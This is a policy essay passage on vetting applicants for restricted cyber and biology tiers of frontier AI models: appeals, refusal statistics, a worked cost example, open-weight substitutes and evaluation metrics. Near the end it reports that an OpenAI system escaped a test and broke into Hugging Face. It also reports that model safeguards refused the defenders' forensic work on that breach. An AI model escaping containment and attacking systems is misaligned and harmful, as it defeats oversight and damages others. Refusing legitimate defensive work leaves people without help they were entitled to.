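The company or government should publish the possible grounds for refusal in advance and tell each refused applicant which one applied and on what facts. A one-line notice that a passport had expired, for example, would let an honest applicant fix the problem. If part of the evidence is secret, the government can give the applicant a summary and let an independent lawyer with a security clearance examine the rest on her behalf. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some national security cases. They generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the client, so they might miss an innocent explanation she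 could have given.

Applicants should receive notice before and after the check. Beforehand, an applicant should know which lists the company will search, who else will receive her name and whether officials will take part in the decision. After a refusal, she should learn who supplied the information behind it so that she can correct it at the source. A company may have to suspend an approved user without warning if an attack seems to be under way, but it can explain soon afterwards.

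An appeal needs a deadline, as a record check does. A sensible limit is the time allowed for the original decision, which is two days for Anthropic's lowest tier. Appeals that involve secret evidence will take longer, but the reviewer should at least have to tell the applicant when to expect an answer.

*Human review* helps only if the reviewer can change the result. The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the first decision and who can look at the documents, ask the applicant questions and overrule the vendor. Anthropic's staff can at least open the records at Persona to review an appeal, whereas OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. A person should always check a name match before the company refuses anyone. Checking 500 matches at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks for one employee.

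Deletion reduces what hackers can steal and what investigators can demand. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with the kind of warrant used in *Chatrie*. A verification vendor could delete ID images soon after approval and keep only the result, the date and a reference number. A government that answers record checks could delete the query, as the FBI must after approving a gun sale. A company that refuses an applicant should keep the file until the time to appeal has run out, because it contains evidence the applicant would need. The company should not use the file for anything else.

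Finally, companies and governments should *publish refusal rates* for each tier, with the number of applications, the grounds for refusal and the results of appeals. Anthropic already publishes similar figures for account bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). About 3% succeeded in the previous six months, based on its earlier figures. Neither percentage measures how often Anthropic bans people wrongly, because few banned users appeal and those who do may differ from the rest.

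To estimate how often it wrongly refuses people, a company would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that were never appealed. If reviewers rechecked 200 refusals and found 20 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. That is precise enough to show whether a rule needs changing, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. EU law already requires online platforms to report on their moderation decisions and complaints, and OpenAI publishes such a report for its European service. Adding refusals of restricted access would be a small step.

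## Choosing a division, with a worked example

Anyone designing a vetting scheme has to decide who does each of the seven jobs. The published proposals are of limited help because most are about whether a model should be released at all or which organisations should get it first, and few cover how to check a person.

### What the main proposals give to government

The argument for letting companies decide is that they know their own models best. AEI, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic discovered the danger of Mythos through its own tests and restricted the model without a government order. AEI expects companies to police themselves to protect their reputation and business, and lawsuits to add to the pressure. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* also leaves the choice to developers, who pick defenders by how critical each one is and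 how securely it can use the model.

In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees object that no single company knows what software and hardware every sector uses. A developer choosing alone may overlook a whole industry, and a firm it leaves out can't tell whether the reason was risk or a lack of connections. They want a public debate to settle who is eligible, what participants must do, who goes first, who coordinates and who sets the rules. Their model is the customs that developed for reporting software flaws, which gave researchers legal protection and manufacturers time to prepare a fix. They don't want a licensing regime. Comcast runs communications networks, so it would probably be eligible itself.

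A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes that NIST write the criteria for trusted partners. An organisation would have to show a specific use in protecting critical infrastructure, good security, a public benefit that matches its commercial gain, and logs of what it does. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million. As a cautionary example, the memo cites a partnership that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set up in 2021 without clear rules for joining. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security firms, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

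None of these authors wants officials to approve every user. The nearest real case is the administration's handling of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The best argument for that approach is that a government has intelligence files and is responsible for the people a company's customers might harm. Dean Ball replies in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

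Two other proposals give the government a strong role in reviewing models rather than users. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory review before release by either CAISI or government-licensed private verifiers. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* would also make review mandatory, but would limit it to about 30 days and set a high bar for any further delay.

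Another group thinks the main problem is that too few defenders have access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the White House to negotiate agreements with developers so that priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators keep their access as models improve. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) proposes that the government also fund tools and send engineers, because a hospital with no spare security staff can't do much with a model alone. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) comes closest to vetting individuals. He wants a "named defender" to have unrestricted use with every action logged, and emergency approval during a major attack. He is an executive at a military software firm and declares a commercial interest in the rules.

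The most common suggestion in biology is that institutions vouch for their researchers, as Feldman and colleagues propose. *BioTIER* notes that other fields already verify people through their institutions, but nobody has done this systematically for AI and biology.

| Proposal | What government would do | Does it explain how to vet individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Test systems, fund research, publish guidance, reward developers that help key defenders | No, though it counts security researchers among the defenders |
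| Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | Identify priority users and negotiate access for them | No, only agencies and organisations |
| Federation of American Scientists | Have research centres test models, decide which models are covered, publish criteria for trusted partners | No, only organisations |
| Aspen Digital | Bring together the parties who settle the rules | No, only organisations |
| CSIS | Review models before release, coordinate repairs, set security standards for the software it buys | No, and it doesn't say how to choose trusted organisations either |
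| Sexton | Review models or license others to do it, and block unsafe ones | No, it says only that trusted defenders should go first |

### An illustrative scheme with 200,000 applicants

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the prices and waiting times. Suppose 200,000 people apply for some level of access and 20 of them intend serious harm. An automatic record check flags 10% of the harmful applicants, or 2 people, because most have no relevant record. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 2,000 people. If a flag means refusal, the check turns away about 1,000 harmless applicants for each harmful one.

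Suppose 5,000 of the people who passed want the top tier, and that 5 of them are malicious. The scheme gives only this group a deeper check, which detects 40% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 3% of the others. The check catches 2 attackers and refuses about 150 honest people, or 75 for each attacker caught. The ratio is better mainly because malicious applicants are ten times as common in this group. Giving the deeper check to all 200,000 applicants instead of the record check would catch 8 attackers but refuse about 6,000 honest people.

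Sixteen of the 20 attackers now have some kind of access. Suppose usage monitoring stops half of them before they do serious damage, and wrongly suspends 0.5% of honest users over a year. Monitoring then stops 8 attackers, twice as many as both entry checks together, and suspends about 1,000 honest users, many of whom could be back at work within a day. But stopping half is optimistic for a capability that an attacker needs to use only once.

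The US clearance agency charges $6 to search the FBI's crime database, so the record check would cost about $1.2 million for everyone. At the price of a Top Secret investigation, the deeper check would cost about $29 million for 5,000 people and $1.2 billion for everyone. The record check takes minutes, while a contractor's employee waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. The agency claimed in June that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But contractors' waits had grown since the start of the year, so a designer shouldn't rely on faster checks yet.

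Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Attackers never stopped | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 of 20 | 2,150 |
| Record check catches 20%, not 10% | 7 of 20 | 2,150 |
| Record check wrongly flags 0.1%, not 1% | 8 of 20 | 350 |
| Deeper check catches 80%, not 40% | 7 of 20 | 2,150 |
| Monitoring stops 20%, not 50% | 13 of 20 | 2,150 |
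| Monitoring stops 80%, not 50% | 3 of 20 | 2,150 |
| Ten times as many attackers | 80 of 200 | 2,150 |

The number of attackers who succeed depends mostly on the quality of monitoring, since doubling the detection rate of either entry check stops only one more attacker. The record check's error rate mostly determines how many honest people are wrongly refused.

The cheapest improvement is to have a person review each flag. If reviewers cleared 95% of the honest people flagged, the record check would wrongly refuse 100 people instead of 2,000. At half an hour per flag, the reviews would take one employee about six months.

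Counting attackers treats them all as equally dangerous, which they aren't. The 3 who get past the deeper check have the most harmful capability, and one of them could do more damage than all the others. To decide whether a check is worth having, a designer also needs to put a value on the harm. Let *H* be the damage an attacker would do in spite of monitoring, and *q* the chance that a refused attacker does the same damage with another tool. As before, *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of attackers the check catches and *f* the share of honest people it rejects. Let *c* be the price of the check per person, *R* the loss from refusing an honest applicant and *D* the loss from making one wait. When attackers are rare, the check is worth having if:

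*sb*(1 − *q*)*H* > *c* + *fR* + *D*

For the top tier, *s* is 0.4, *b* is 0.001, *f* is 0.03 and *c* is $5,890. Suppose refusing an honest applicant costs $50,000. If nobody had to wait and no attacker had an alternative, the check would pay for itself if an attacker would do more than about $18 million of damage. If an eight-month wait costs each applicant $40,000 in lost work, that threshold rises to about $118 million, so delay matters much more than the price of the investigation. With no wait but a 90% chance that the attacker finds another tool, the threshold would be about $185 million.

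### What companies and officials stand to lose

A company and an official can read the same file and reach opposite decisions because they bear the losses from different mistakes. Suppose a company earns $20,000 from a top-tier customer and would lose $5 million if that customer turned out to be an attacker. It can expect to profit from approving any applicant with less than about a 0.4% chance of being an attacker. The average top-tier applicant in the example has a 0.1% chance, so the company approves.

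If an official gets 2,000 times as much blame for approving an attacker as for refusing an honest applicant, the official is safer refusing anyone with more than about a 0.05% chance of being an attacker. That includes the average applicant. The company ignores most of the damage to other people, and the official ignores the flaws that a refused defender would have fixed.

The company's limit is much stricter for small customers. A freelancer who pays $250 a year is worth approving only if the chance of an attack is below about 1 in 20,000.

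Sexton worries about slow officials too, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. In June 2026 the agency approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Officials rarely lose their jobs over such delays. Private verifiers could instead approve users with little scrutiny, because the AI companies would be paying them.

The Federation of American Scientists memo has a partial answer, though for testing models rather than vetting users. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which depend on government money and can take little outside work, and estimates a first-year cost of $30–75 million. Such a centre could also test how well companies and agencies vet users, for much less money. The memo also objects to the NSA both helping to set the capability threshold and deciding which models meet it. For the same reason,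 whoever writes the criteria for users shouldn't decide individual cases.

### Assigning the jobs

A single division won't suit every capability. The table gives one reasonable division for a middle cyber tier, which lets users write exploits, and another for a top biology tier, which helps scientists work on the most dangerous pathogens.

| Job | Middle cyber tier | Top biology tier |
|---|---|---|
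| Identity proofing | Company, through a vendor | Institution, in person, with a document check by the company |
| Record check | Government, giving a limited answer | Government, using existing approval for pathogen work where possible |
| Background investigation | None | Government, for the few people who need the riskiest functions |
| Purpose review | Company, after an employer or client confirms the work | Institution confirms the project, company's biologists assess it |
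| Decision | Company, under criteria the government publishes | Company and government must both agree |
| Tying approval to an account | Company | Company, for one named project |
| Usage monitoring | Company | Company, with a contact at the institution |
| Continuous vetting | Government | Government |
| Withdrawal | Company, immediately | Company or government, immediately |
| Appeal | Outside reviewer | Outside reviewer with a security clearance |

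Most of the choices in the cyber tier are meant to save time, because the defenders' lead is short. The company decides whom to admit because it can act within days and already sees how people use the model. The government publishes the criteria so that the company can't simply admit its best customers. The government also has to return the record check by a deadline, and if the result is late, the applicant gets a lower tier until it arrives.

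The freelance security researcher could qualify for this tier, though neither company's current rules would let her in. A client would confirm that it hired her, and her approval would cover only that client's systems. If she looks for flaws in commercial software without a client, the AI company's own experts would have to judge her published record. That review costs more than her subscription brings in, so the published criteria would need to require the company to do it.

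Biology is different because an attacker gains more from AI than a defender does. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which a model can supply, while defenders mostly lack physical things, such as vaccine factories and air-cleaning equipment. Giving scientists early access to a model is therefore less likely to put society ahead of an attacker, and a wrong approval could be disastrous. A slow check is also easier to accept in biology because there are far fewer users and many plan their projects months in advance.

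Passing the check shouldn't give a user access to everything. *BioTIER* recommends that models refuse one class of dangerous content to everyone except researchers who test whether developers have removed it from the training data. It would also keep some limits on the most dangerous pathogens even for verified scientists.

Another designer could reasonably change several of these choices. In the cyber tier, the record check catches only 2 of the 20 attackers and lets the government see who wants to write exploits. A designer who worries about surveillance, or whose applicants mostly live in countries where the checker has few records, could drop the check and spend the effort on monitoring. A designer who distrusts companies more than officials could have the government approve organisations in this tier, but would need to show that the government can do so in days.

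In biology, the case for involving officials depends on how much AI helps attackers. Fist and colleagues accept that its measured benefit to novices was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have since improved on every biology benchmark. A designer who gives that result a lot of weight could leave the decision to the institution and the company. This would also reassure scientists who don't want officials to know about their research. A designer who fears a pandemic above all might restrict the tier to a few government laboratories instead of offering it commercially. The two designers would mainly disagree about the size of *H*, which vetting statistics cannot settle.

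### When attackers can download a substitute

All of this assumes that refusing someone access keeps them from getting the capability. That stops being true once anyone can download a comparable model. Even before then, vetting becomes less valuable as substitutes improve.

Estimates of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best downloadable model the institute tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. It matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and in a simulated attack on a company network it got as far as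 one released almost seven months earlier. Cost wouldn't stop an attacker, since each attempt on the network cost an estimated $46, about half as much as with the closed model.

These averages can mislead because a restricted tier is meant for the newest and most dangerous skills. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a stronger Chinese model in July, shortly before its planned release for download. The testers asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On the simulated network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten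 attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the hardest tasks.

Fist and colleagues used a lag of about eight months to predict that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so by that estimate an equivalent is due now. But developers can choose to limit their models' hacking abilities. When Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, announced that model's successor in October, it said it had removed hacking data from the training material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with downloadable models. China had also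 just proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware. Other developers may not do the same as Moonshot, so restrictions on skills at the level of Mythos Preview will probably stop being useful soon. Restrictions on the skills that newer models add should last longer.

Defenders have already needed a substitute for commercial models. In July, an OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work because the evidence consisted of attack commands and exploits. Ondrejka recounts that the team then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Refusing the team's requests gave no protection against anyone who could download the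 same model.

General models offer little protection in biology either. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI and was only a few months behind leading American models on them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Vetting users of a top biology tier is therefore worthwhile only for abilities that such open-weight models lack. An attacker would still need DNA and a laboratory, so DNA suppliers' checks will remain useful even if vetting AI users doesn't.

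A scheme should have a rule for closing its tiers. For example, an independent tester could run the best downloadable model on each tier's tasks every three months. When the downloadable model performs about as well as the restricted one, the company would move that capability to a lower tier with lighter checks. The restricted model's lead, meaning the time until a downloadable model matches it, also limits how long a check can take. If the lead is five months, a two-week check uses up about 9% of it and a two-month check about 40%.

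### How to judge a scheme in operation

A year without a known attack is weak evidence that vetting works. If none of 5,000 approved users misuses a model in a year, the true rate of misuse could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000. Real attackers are too rare to show how often vetting catches them, so evaluators have to create test cases. If testers submit 100 fake malicious applications and the scheme catches 40, its true detection rate for applications like those is probably between 31% and 50%.

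Ondrejka suggests starting with how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool, which he says nobody measures. He would also track how often models refuse approved work, how long it takes to assess a live attack, and how much defenders rely on foreign models. Adding measures of error, fairness and results gives the following set:

| Measure | How to collect it | Reason to change the scheme |
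|---|---|---|
| Time to access | Median and slowest 10% of cases, by tier | The wait uses up much of the lead over downloadable models |
| False refusals | Recheck a random sample of refused applicants | One rule causes most of the mistakes |
| Detection at entry | Fake applications with known faults | A costly check catches no more than a cheap one |
| Detection in use | Testers misuse approved accounts | Testers finish an attack before anyone suspends them |
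| Refusals of approved work | Sample requests from vetted users | Users turn to models with fewer safeguards |
| Who gets in | Approval rates for small firms, individuals and foreign applicants | Large customers do better with the same evidence |
| Defensive results | Flaws repaired, not just found | Approved organisations have access but fix little |
| Substitutes | Test the best downloadable model on the tier's tasks | It performs about as well as the restricted model |

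Whoever runs the scheme shouldn't collect all of these figures alone. A company has a reason to understate misuse, and an agency has a reason to overlook the people it kept waiting. An outside evaluator could run the fake applications, recheck the refusals, and publish the results for companies and officials side by side. The scheme should set the thresholds for change before the first results arrive, because afterwards each party can easily argue that its own numbers are good enough.
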